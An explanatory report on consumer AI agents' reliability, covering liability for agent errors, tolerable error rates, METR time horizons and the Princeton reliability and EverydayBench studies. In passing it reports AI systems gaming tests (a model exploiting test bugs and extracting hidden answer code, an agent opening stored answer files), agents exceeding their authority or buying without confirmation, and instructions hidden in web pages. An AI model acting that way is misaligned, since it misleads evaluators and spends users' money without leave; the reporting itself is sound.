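The two tests use the total loss, but each party tends to count only the part that it pays. In the earlier example of a $300 error, an owner who bears the whole loss and gains $1 from each payment will tolerate one error in 300. If a card company refunds everything except $15 worth of time on the phone, the same owner will tolerate one in 15. A card company that earns 50 cents on each payment and refunds $285 will tolerate only one in 570. A maker that earns ten cents and refunds nothing will tolerate any error rate that doesn't hurt its reputation. (The fees are invented.) An assistant with one error in 400 would therefore satisfy the maker and the owner, but not the card company.

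American banks have begun to make customers bear the losses from AI agents' mistakes. Under terms added in November, Citi (2026) treats anything a third-party agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer. The customer is responsible for the agent's misreadings, its unintended actions and even actions that exceed its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The clause doesn't apply to Citi's own AI tools. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises similar terms that took effect on 24 November, under which the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may block agents it doesn't want.

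This is less new than it sounds. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including transactions "you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The bank's position is reasonable. It sees a valid login and a payment, but not what the customer told the agent, so it can't distinguish an error from a change of mind. Still, a customer has usually known a human helper for years, and can't judge an agent in the same way. The legal exception may also matter, because federal law limits what American consumers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers. Courts may have to decide whether a payment beyond the agent's instructions counts as unauthorised.

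Until agents improve, a bank can also reduce the possible loss by giving them read-only access. Blaze Media (2026), which relays reports that banks had detected agents in customers' accounts, quotes the investor David Sacks in favour of this as an interim step. A read-only agent can still leak or misreport a balance, but it can't transfer money.

American Express, by contrast, has promised to pay for some errors itself. Its executive Luke Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that a customer who asks for green shoes and gets a non-refundable red pair would not bear the cost. The terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce* (2026) are narrower than this example suggests. They cover US credit cards and agents registered with the company, and they apply "in the future". The agent must first send a record of what the customer approved, and the customer must try to return the goods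 where possible. The company may refuse a claim when nobody can verify what the customer wanted, as with a request for the "best" or a "really nice" item.

These conditions make sense for a company that has to pay for errors. Amex can recognise an error only by comparing the purchase with an instruction, so in October it published a framework for recording instructions, with details such as the merchant and the maximum budget. The framework had no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). It would have helped in the Davos case only if the user had stated a budget. If he had approved only "get me a speaking slot", the $30,000 purchase would have matched his instruction, and there would have been no error to refund.

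Mușat (2026) reports in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* that the company would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud instead of agent error. It is less clear what happens when an intact agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The authority also tells businesses to have a person actively check that the agent is making correct decisions. Because a retailer can't pass the blame to the supplier, it has a strong reason to choose a low error rate for its refund agent.

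The guidance covers agents that businesses use with their customers, and doesn't settle who pays when a customer's own agent orders the wrong thing. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Downes writes that nobody yet knows whether the usual British card protections would apply to purchases made inside an AI platform.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a death in the family, that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline didn't accept claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible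 for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The well-known decision against Air Canada over its chatbot is narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada lost because it was negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't need to decide whether better terms would have protected it.

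Moffatt emailed for months and then brought a case himself. If only one wronged customer in 20 did the same, and each won C$812, the airline would pay about C$41 per error, roughly a sixteenth of what each customer lost. Such a company will tolerate about 16 times as many errors as its customers would, even under a rule that makes it fully responsible for them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further for some kinds of harm. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Moffatt had to prove negligence, but under the directive an injured person needs to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, and the person shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the maker rebuts it.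 The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account how the maker presented it. So advertising a product with the words "you need not check" could count against the maker. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Nobody knows how courts will apply that defence to a model's unpredictable mistakes.

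The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally, such as a folder of family photographs. An $840 payment on an $84 bill seems to fall outside it, so the owner would have to rely on contract law or the bank's goodwill. The new rules are therefore likely to make vendors more careful about deletions and medical advice than about ordinary payments.

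Coverage will also be uneven at first, because each member state has to write the directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones, according to Mondaq. The United Kingdom is further behind, with its Law Commission consulting until January 2027 on similar treatment for software and AI, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

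### Tolerable error rates by stake

The table below gives illustrative error rates for four levels of stakes. Each rate is the lower of the limits from the two tests, counting the full loss no matter who bears it and assuming a reviewer catches 90 per cent of harmful actions. If a loss falls on somebody who never agreed to the risk, the action belongs at least one row further down.

The bodily-harm row uses $10 million per death, roughly what American agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. People may find even the resulting rate of one in 1.8 million too lax. If 10 million patients each renewed ten prescriptions a year through an AI, that rate would allow about 56 deaths a year. A regulator would probably also require the AI to do no worse than the pharmacists or doctors it replaces.

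An assistant that causes harm in one of every 100 actions meets only the first of these rates. It meets the first two if it causes harm in one of every 1,000.

| Stakes | Example | Tolerable error rate per action (illustrative) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and cheap | A late fee; the wrong brand of coffee | 1 in 36 | Loss $20; task worth $1; review costs $0.50; the owner notices in time to put it right |
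| Costly but recoverable | A payment to the wrong company | 1 in 540 | Average loss $300, including owners who never notice; task worth $1; review costs $0.50 |
| Irreversible | A non-refundable $30,000 fee | 1 in 100,000 | Loss weighted as $55,000 for a household with $40,000; task worth $1; review costs $0.50 |
| Bodily harm | A fatal error in renewing a prescription | 1 in 1.8 million | Loss $10 million; task worth $20; review by a pharmacist costs $5 |

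## Converting accuracy per step into failures per task and per user

The table above gives tolerable error rates per action, but makers and researchers often measure accuracy per step or per task. The arithmetic for converting between them is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whether one error makes another more likely.

### From steps to tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, then

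probability of completing the task = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would complete only about 50 per cent of 70-step tasks. Booking a family holiday could easily take 70 steps, counting every page opened and every field filled in. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, the agent could get only about one step in 7,000 wrong.

This is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs some of its errors. If it repairs nine in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it completes 93 per cent of 70-step tasks. Repair seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But an agent can only repair errors it can still undo, such as opening the wrong web page. It may be unable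 to recover a payment sent to the wrong company.

The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in a few tasks. Suppose one task in 20 involves an unreadable scan, and the agent gets a fifth of the steps in that task wrong but makes no errors in the other 19. It still gets 99 per cent of all steps right, but it now completes 95 per cent of 70-step tasks.

Errors can also cause further errors, in which case the formula overstates the success rate. A maker that tests each step separately, with correct inputs, won't see how the agent performs after it has misread an earlier page. If the error rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent halfway through a 70-step task, the agent completes 35 per cent of such tasks instead of 50. An error can also affect later tasks. An assistant that saves a wrong account number in its address book will send every later payment for that payee to the wrong place.

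A system can complete more tasks without making fewer harmful errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments on hierarchies in which agents delegated work to other agents. In some hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more of the work.

### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants each pay 90 per cent of bills correctly. The erratic one has a 90 per cent chance of paying any given bill correctly. The consistent one always gets nine kinds of bill right and always gets a tenth kind wrong, such as the plumber's handwritten invoices.

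*Pass^k* is the probability that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. The erratic assistant's chance of paying the electricity bill correctly eight months in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. For the consistent assistant, pass^8 averaged over all ten bills is still 90 per cent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy can't distinguish these two assistants. They propose a separate measure, outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The erratic assistant scores 0.64 and the consistent one scores 1. An assistant that got every bill wrong would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

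Only the consistent assistant can safely work alone, and only if its owner knows which bills it gets wrong. The owner can then pay the plumber by hand and leave the other nine bills to the assistant. The owner can't divide the bills this way with the erratic assistant, because it may get any bill wrong in any month. If the owner doesn't know that the consistent assistant gets the plumber's bill wrong, that assistant is no safer than the erratic one, and it may be less safe if the plumber's bill is the largest. The owner will probably find out after a few months, unless the mistake is one that nobody notices. An update could also change which bills the assistant gets wrong.

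A maker might make the erratic assistant safe by having it work out each payment three times and pay only when all three results agree. If its errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 1,000 bills. The assistant would return about 27 per cent of bills to the owner, which is a nuisance but much better than paying one in ten wrongly. Repeating the calculation would not help the consistent assistant, which would make the same mistake three times.

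Evidence on real agents suggests that an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed tests in which 26 AI systems attempted up to 228 software tasks, usually several times each. If each attempt had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the system and the task's length, about 60 per cent of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 per cent, so these agents resemble the consistent assistant more than the independence formula assumes. Consistency helps a maker that can find its product's weak tasks before its customers do, but doesn't mean the agents are reliable enough. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

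### Time horizons and the half-life model

The tests that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed come from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It relies on an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks that have no usable timings. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks the results.

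METR fits a curve to the system's success rate against the human working time. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. A 50 per cent horizon of four hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It doesn't measure how long the system itself takes or how long it can work before it makes a mistake.

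The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. In the model of Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in human minutes. This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. The 50 per cent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom: an agent that has a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from

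horizon at p = 50 per cent horizon × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5).

The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, the 99 per cent horizon about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9 per cent horizon about 1/690.

METR's measurements at 80 per cent allow a check of the model:

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
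| Claude Opus 4.5 (METR's old suite) | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The half-life model is slightly too optimistic for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system when Ord wrote, and too optimistic by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. Single results like these are noisy. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its 50 per cent estimate rose by 11 per cent for Opus 4.5 and by 55 per cent for GPT-5 (METR, 2026). Still, the half-life model is too optimistic for all three systems.

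Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The rate is constant if the curve's parameter k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is only 0.15 of the 50 per cent horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than a constant rate would give. A declining failure rate makes an agent better at very long tasks than the half-life model suggests, but worse at short ones, which include most consumer errands.

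An agent's average failure rate can fall as tasks go on without any task becoming safer, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 3 per cent risk. The average risk is 1.55 per cent in the first minute. After 100 minutes the agent has already failed nearly all the risky tasks, so the average risk among those still going is about 0.25 per cent. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

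Repeated attempts can help show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao compared the curve for a single success with the curve for two successes in a row, and the data didn't clearly show a falling risk for any model. METR's older data suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's results also rest on assumptions the data can't confirm, such as that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one. For now, an owner has no good reason to stop watching an agent just because its first hour went well.

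According to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the curve may reflect overall difficulty rather than a chain of steps. A task's length may work more like a chess opponent's rating, with longer tasks being harder to beat, so a task could be long without containing many separate chances to fail. In the simplest version, the odds of success halve when the task doubles in length. The 80 per cent horizon is then a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is 1/99 of it. The first ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly.

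### Why no current suite can measure 99 per cent

A bill-paying assistant has to be right far more than 80 per cent of the time, so a 99 or 99.9 per cent horizon would be more useful. The half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes and a 99.9 per cent horizon of 25 seconds. METR's curve for Opus 4.5, which passes through both measured values in the table, gives about seven seconds when extended to 99 per cent and about a tenth of a second when extended to 99.9 per cent.

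A horizon of a tenth of a second is too uncertain to take literally, because these estimates extend a curve far beyond the success rates that the data can establish. At those rates, curves that fit the measured results about equally well can give very different horizons. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

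More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't solve the problem. Repeated attempts at a task so often all succeed or all fail that they add less information than they appear to. METR's suite has 228 tasks, which range from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Even if they were all the same length, an agent with a true success rate of 99 per cent would fail only about two, and one with a rate of 99.9 per cent would most likely fail none. Two tasks with faulty marking programs would make a perfect agent look like a 99 per cent one.

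Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty over part of its range. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so an owner can't assume that a five-minute errand is much safer to delegate than a 25-minute one. Many household errands fall within that range, but METR's tasks are software work, and the pattern may be different for shopping or bills.

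Problems with marking can change even the 50 per cent horizon. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it obtained horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the system cheated. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Under the half-life model, a 50 per cent horizon of 11.3 hours would give a 99 per cent horizon of ten minutes, and one of 270 hours would give nearly four hours.

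Consumers have reason to care about the lower value. An assistant told to get a late fee waived might succeed by inventing a death in the family, but most people wouldn't want it to lie in their name. METR's post also had to pass review by OpenAI's communications and legal teams, so it isn't fully independent.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), in The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that means the models succeed on half of 40-hour tasks, the half-life model gives a task length of about 35 minutes for 99 per cent success and three and a half minutes for 99.9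 per cent. The comparison with METR's earlier measurements suggests the real figures are shorter.

The update added longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Planning a funeral or choosing a school is more like these judgment tasks than like code that a program can mark. Progress on real work may also be slower than progress on tests. In the data on how OpenAI's staff work with AI that Ramez Naam uses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest.

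### From tasks to users

A success rate that sounds high for one task can still make a failure likely over a year of daily use. Suppose a person gives an assistant three tasks a day, or 1,095 a year, and it completes 99.9 per cent of them. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 67 per cent.

Most failures may be harmless, such as a restaurant booking that the assistant couldn't make and said so. The last column of this table assumes that one failure in ten does harm:

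| Success rate per task | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least one harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11 | almost certain | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 67% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.11 | 10% | 1% |

Even the top row may be generous for current products. GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent overall in OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks such as shopping and budgeting, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3 per cent. If the 80 per cent is a share of completed tasks, a person with three tasks a day could expect about 219 failures a year. However, some of the lost marks may be for answers that were incomplete rather than wrong, and some failures, such as a disappointing meal plan, seldom do much harm.

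In the middle row of the table, the assistant makes one harmful error in 10,000 tasks. That rate is well within the illustrative limit of one in 540 for a payment to the wrong company, but ten times the limit for a non-refundable $30,000 fee.

The share of failures that do harm can also change as a product improves. If one failure in ten is harmful, a maker could raise the success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent by fixing only the harmless failures, in which the assistant gave up and told its owner. Failures would fall by nine-tenths, but all the remaining ones would be harmful. The owner would still have a 67 per cent chance of at least one harmful error a year.

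All these chances assume that failures are spread evenly across users, but the evidence that assistants fail repeatedly on the same tasks makes this doubtful. Suppose only one user in ten has the kind of tasks that the assistant gets wrong. With the same 99.9 per cent success rate overall, 90 per cent of users would have no failures in a year and the rest would have about 11 each. Those with failures might be people with handwritten invoices, accounts at small banks or names that forms don't accept. The assistant would be 99 per cent accurate for them, but they couldn't tell this from the maker's average.

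## Reading benchmark scores as evidence of reliability

Most accuracy figures that makers publish come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. An average over those tasks doesn't show how much damage the failures do, whether the agent keeps failing the same tasks, or whether its own confidence predicted the failures. The 2026 Princeton University study that proposed outcome consistency also measured these things separately from accuracy.

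### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. A program checks the short final answer against a key, and people typically get more than 90 per cent right. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. A simulated customer asks for a refund or a different flight, and the agent passes if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

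Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions as a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and typos. In further runs, they made tools fail at random and changed data formats, such as how dates appear in a database. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used the results to calculate 12 measures in four groups.

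*Consistency* covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time. The result matters most to an owner, and outcome consistency, the (2p − 1)² score from the previous section, measures how consistent it is. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

*Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

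*Predictability* covers whether the agent's stated confidence is any guide to its success. One component is *calibration*. The researchers group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share the agent got right:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (group's share of all tasks × gap between average confidence and share correct).

Suppose the bill-paying assistant is 95 per cent confident about 600 bills and gets 90 per cent of them right. Suppose it is also 70 per cent confident about another 400 and gets 80 per cent of those right. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10), or 0.93.

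An owner can't tell which bills to check from good calibration alone. An assistant that is 90 per cent confident about every bill and gets 90 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect payments. The study therefore also measures *discrimination*, the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average.

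For *safety*, a second AI model reads the record of each task and looks for violations of set rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It also grades how serious they are, and the researchers convert the grades into weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks).

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

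### What improved and what did not

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The most consistent of the 15 agents had an outcome consistency of 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. It succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 14 to 20 per cent of tasks, depending on how the runs split. For the least consistent agent, at 0.55, this happened on roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and the researchers suggest that a model's results vary more when it has more ways to solve a problem.

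Much lower consistency figures are still circulating. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30 to 75 per cent for 14 models. The formula in that version mistakenly gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so the old figures are the share of tasks with unanimous results. Outside readers found the error, and the published version corrects it. The new figures are higher mainly because a four-to-one split now scores 0.36 instead of zero, so anyone who compares the two sets will see an improvement that didn't happen.

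Agents' results also still depend on how the instructions are worded. The agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 84 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers paraphrased the task, and the others kept between 76 and 96 per cent. Some of this loss may come from faulty paraphrases. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote them, and the filters the paper describes remove only formatting debris and very short texts, so a paraphrase that left out a detail could have remained in the test.

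Most agents coped well with failing tools, but the test was milder than it sounds. The researchers injected a fault into 20 per cent of calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent.

Two things clearly improved. The newest models' confidence is closer to their actual success rate, and they break far fewer rules. The scores of two agents on the airline tasks, from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page and Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page, give an idea of the size of the change. (Claude 3 Haiku was a small model even when it came out, so part of the difference is size rather than progress.)

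| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy kept after paraphrasing | 100% | 87% |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Tasks with a violation | 64% | 5% |
| Average severity of violations | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Violations became about 12 times rarer but hardly less severe, although GPT-5.2 committed so few that its average severity is based on a handful of cases. Its safety score of 0.97 sounds better than its rate of one violation in every 20 tasks. Some violations do no harm, such as when an agent skips an identity check on a customer who turns out to be genuine. But the most common violations for all the models were wrong charges and refunds, which cost somebody money.

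The table also shows that "consistency barely improved" understates the progress. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 largely by failing the same tasks every time. Together, the accuracy and consistency figures imply that GPT-5.2 succeeded on every run of more than a third of the tasks, while Claude 3 Haiku did so on no more than about one in eight. An owner would notice that difference, but the consistency score leaves it out because it is designed to be independent of accuracy.

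The discrimination results give the least support to the hope that agents can work alone and ask for help when they are unsure. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, more of the models had some ability to do this, but the newest ones were no better at it and a few were worse. The researchers also asked for the rating only after the agent had finished the task, whereas an agent that pays bills would have to give it before sending the money.

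The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages back and forth, and another scaffold might have produced different profiles. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged safety. The choice of measures was partly subjective, although the researchers fixed the list before running any experiments. They also switched off the models' deliberate randomness where possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in these tests.

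The researchers also left out deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in an email, which any assistant with access to an inbox will face. They argue that their measures could have given early warning of several well-known failures, including a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without its user's confirmation. That may be right, but they matched the measures to the failures afterwards and didn't test the products involved.

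### Whether enough accuracy would settle the matter

An agent that gets everything right is automatically consistent, and it can always be fully confident without being wrong. Someone could therefore object that separate measures of reliability are redundant and that makers should simply raise accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that is 100 per cent accurate, but they say present agents are nowhere near that. Below 100 per cent, two equally accurate agents can still differ in consistency as much as the two bill payers do. They also expect agents to keep falling short, since researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. This last argument is weak for consumer products, because a task such as paying an electricity bill doesn't get harder when the benchmarks do.

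In their blog post, the researchers estimate that the objection would become correct for high-stakes, unsupervised work once agents are 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that. The tolerable error rates calculated earlier suggest a wider range. If the worst outcome is a $20 late fee, one harmful error in 36 is acceptable, so about 97 per cent accuracy would be enough even if every failure did harm. On the same assumption, a task that risks an irreversible $30,000 mistake needs about 99.999 per cent, and renewing prescriptions needs more. The objection could therefore become correct fairly soon for errands where mistakes cost little, but remain wrong for years in medicine.

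The post also mentions that extending the reliability trend in a straight line would take agents to 100 per cent in about three years. The researchers reject this projection because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. Even a perfect reliability score would not mean that the agent made no mistakes, because an agent that always failed and always predicted its failure would get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability.

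### Benchmarks of ordinary consumer tasks

A test closer to running a household than GAIA or an airline's help desk would have agents shop, book and send messages on ordinary websites, but the results depend heavily on whether those websites are real. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested browsing agents on purpose-built pages for booking a flight, shopping and using a forum, and every agent completed every task, typically within three minutes. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reviews past studies and reports that agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results had suggested.

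The same review points out that a failure on a live site may be partly caused by the site, because a shop can block agents or leave out information they need. The cause makes no difference to someone waiting for groceries, but it matters when judging a maker's claim, since a shop can change its policy towards agents overnight even if the model stays the same.

Live testing is also difficult because nobody wants to place hundreds of real orders. *ClawBench* (2026) has agents fill in real forms on live sites with a user's details, then intercepts the final request before it takes effect. Of these designs, it comes closest to testing the actions for which today's assistants ask permission. It still can't test what happens after the request is sent, such as the bank declining the card or the hotel charging for the wrong week.

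*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the best recent benchmark of everyday requests. Its 77 tasks cover shopping, travel, careers, health, public affairs and several other areas. One task is to find a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking, and another is to find one to three studio flats to rent. Because many answers could be right, at least three people agreed in advance on the conditions any good answer must meet, an average of 7.6 per task. These include things a reasonable person would expect without saying so, such as advice about the cold for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

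A program checks the arithmetic and format of each answer. An AI model, GPT-5.4, opens the web pages that the agent cited, checks whether they support the agent's claims, and then marks each part of the answer from 1 to 5. An answer passes if it gets at least 85 per cent overall and no part scores below 3. When two people repeated samples of the marking, GPT-5.4 agreed with them about the quality of answers almost as often as they agreed with each other. It agreed with them less well than they did with each other about whether a page supported a claim.

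The study tested 23 combinations of model and agent software. The two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 42 of 77 tasks (54.55 per cent). The pass rate across all 1,771 runs was 32.3 per cent. Even the high-scoring agents lost most marks on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. The cheaper agents did worse on everything, and their most common faults were missing or badly formatted files and failure to look into some of the user's needs.

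These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent. Astra must have passed fewer than 55 per cent of the tasks in EverydayBench, since the two Claude models shared first place. Both figures could be right, because the tests use different tasks and marking. But a customer who saw only the 80 per cent would think Astra much more reliable than the EverydayBench result suggests.

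EverydayBench doesn't measure harmful errors. Its tasks end in a recommendation, a plan or a file, which a person can still reject. Many of the failures would waste an evening at worst, but an unsupported claim about a flat's rent or move-in costs can do real damage to someone who relies on it. Both kinds of failure count equally in the pass rate.

### How the marking moves the number

A headline score depends on many decisions that are not reported beside it. For example, Cuadron and colleagues found wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions among the 24 faulty airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues relied on this 2025 check. If the key had been wrong for all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would have scored 52 per cent.

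The Princeton group found that every agent was significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, though the sound tasks may also be easier. Calibration was higher too, because an agent that is confident and correct but marked wrong looks overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably change, which makes sense because an agent that gives the right answer five times and is marked wrong each time is still consistent.

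The group's own software also had faults, some of which could inflate scores and one of which lowered them. Princeton explains on its tracker that the agent could open a folder that stored each GAIA question with its answer. File names revealed that it was taking a well-known test, and in many cases it went to websites that host copies of the answers. A missing piece of code also made it fail every question that came with an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers found and fixed all of these faults before final publication, which is a reason to trust their scores more than those of a maker that has never reported such a check.

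Partial credit can raise a score considerably. An agent that finds the right flat but miscalculates the deposit gets most of the credit if the score is an average over the parts, but none if the test requires a complete answer. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues marked a fixed set of answers and got an average score of 69 per cent, well above the pass rate of any agent they tested. The average may matter to someone who plans to check and finish the work, but the share of complete answers is the relevant figure for an assistant working alone. Even EverydayBench's "strict" pass rate is a little generous, because part of an answer can score 3 and pass without fully doing its job.

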